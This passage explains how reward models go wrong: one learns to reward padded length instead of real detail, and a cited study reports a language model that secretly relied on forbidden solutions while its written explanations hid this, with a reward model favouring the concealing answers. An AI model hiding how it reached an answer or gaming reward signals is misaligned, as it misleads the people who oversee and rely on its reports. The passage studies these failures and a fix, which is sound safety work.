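The leak on the padded pairs is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. It raises the predicted probability that a rater prefers the padded answer from 52% to 62%. The reward for two real facts increases by only 0.05. Raters who wrote "more detailed" probably meant the facts, but the model mostly learned to reward length, which occurred together with detail in the training data.

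The other two models help identify the cause. Shuffled rationales raise the reward for padding by only 0.02, so extra text alone does not produce the effect. Replacing the mentions of detail removes most of the effect, which suggests that those mentions are the main cause. If repeated training runs typically differ by 0.03, the developer can treat the 0.02 as noise but not the 0.40.

A human comparison shows whether the change is harmful. If 40% of people prefer the padded answers, the matching score difference is log(40/60), or −0.41. The model trained without text already overestimates this difference by 0.51, and the true rationales increase the error to 0.91. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would see a one-point improvement and keep the rationales.

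### Explanations inside the scored output

Explanatory text can also mislead a reward model when it is part of the scored output. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model maths problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. Replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one lowered the model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, so the model had been relying on it. This reliance almost never appeared in its written explanations.

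A reward model is given the explanation but not the process that produced the answer. In this experiment, it gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the solutions and lower scores to those that acknowledged using them. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share that acknowledged using the solutions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. The selection favoured correct answers but did not reward honesty about how they were found.

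The tests with true and shuffled rationales would not detect this problem, because it does not involve a rater's rationale. Ferreira and colleagues instead ran each prompt again without the forbidden solution. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the language model had used the solution, before the reward model scored it. This made the language model less likely to give misleading explanations.
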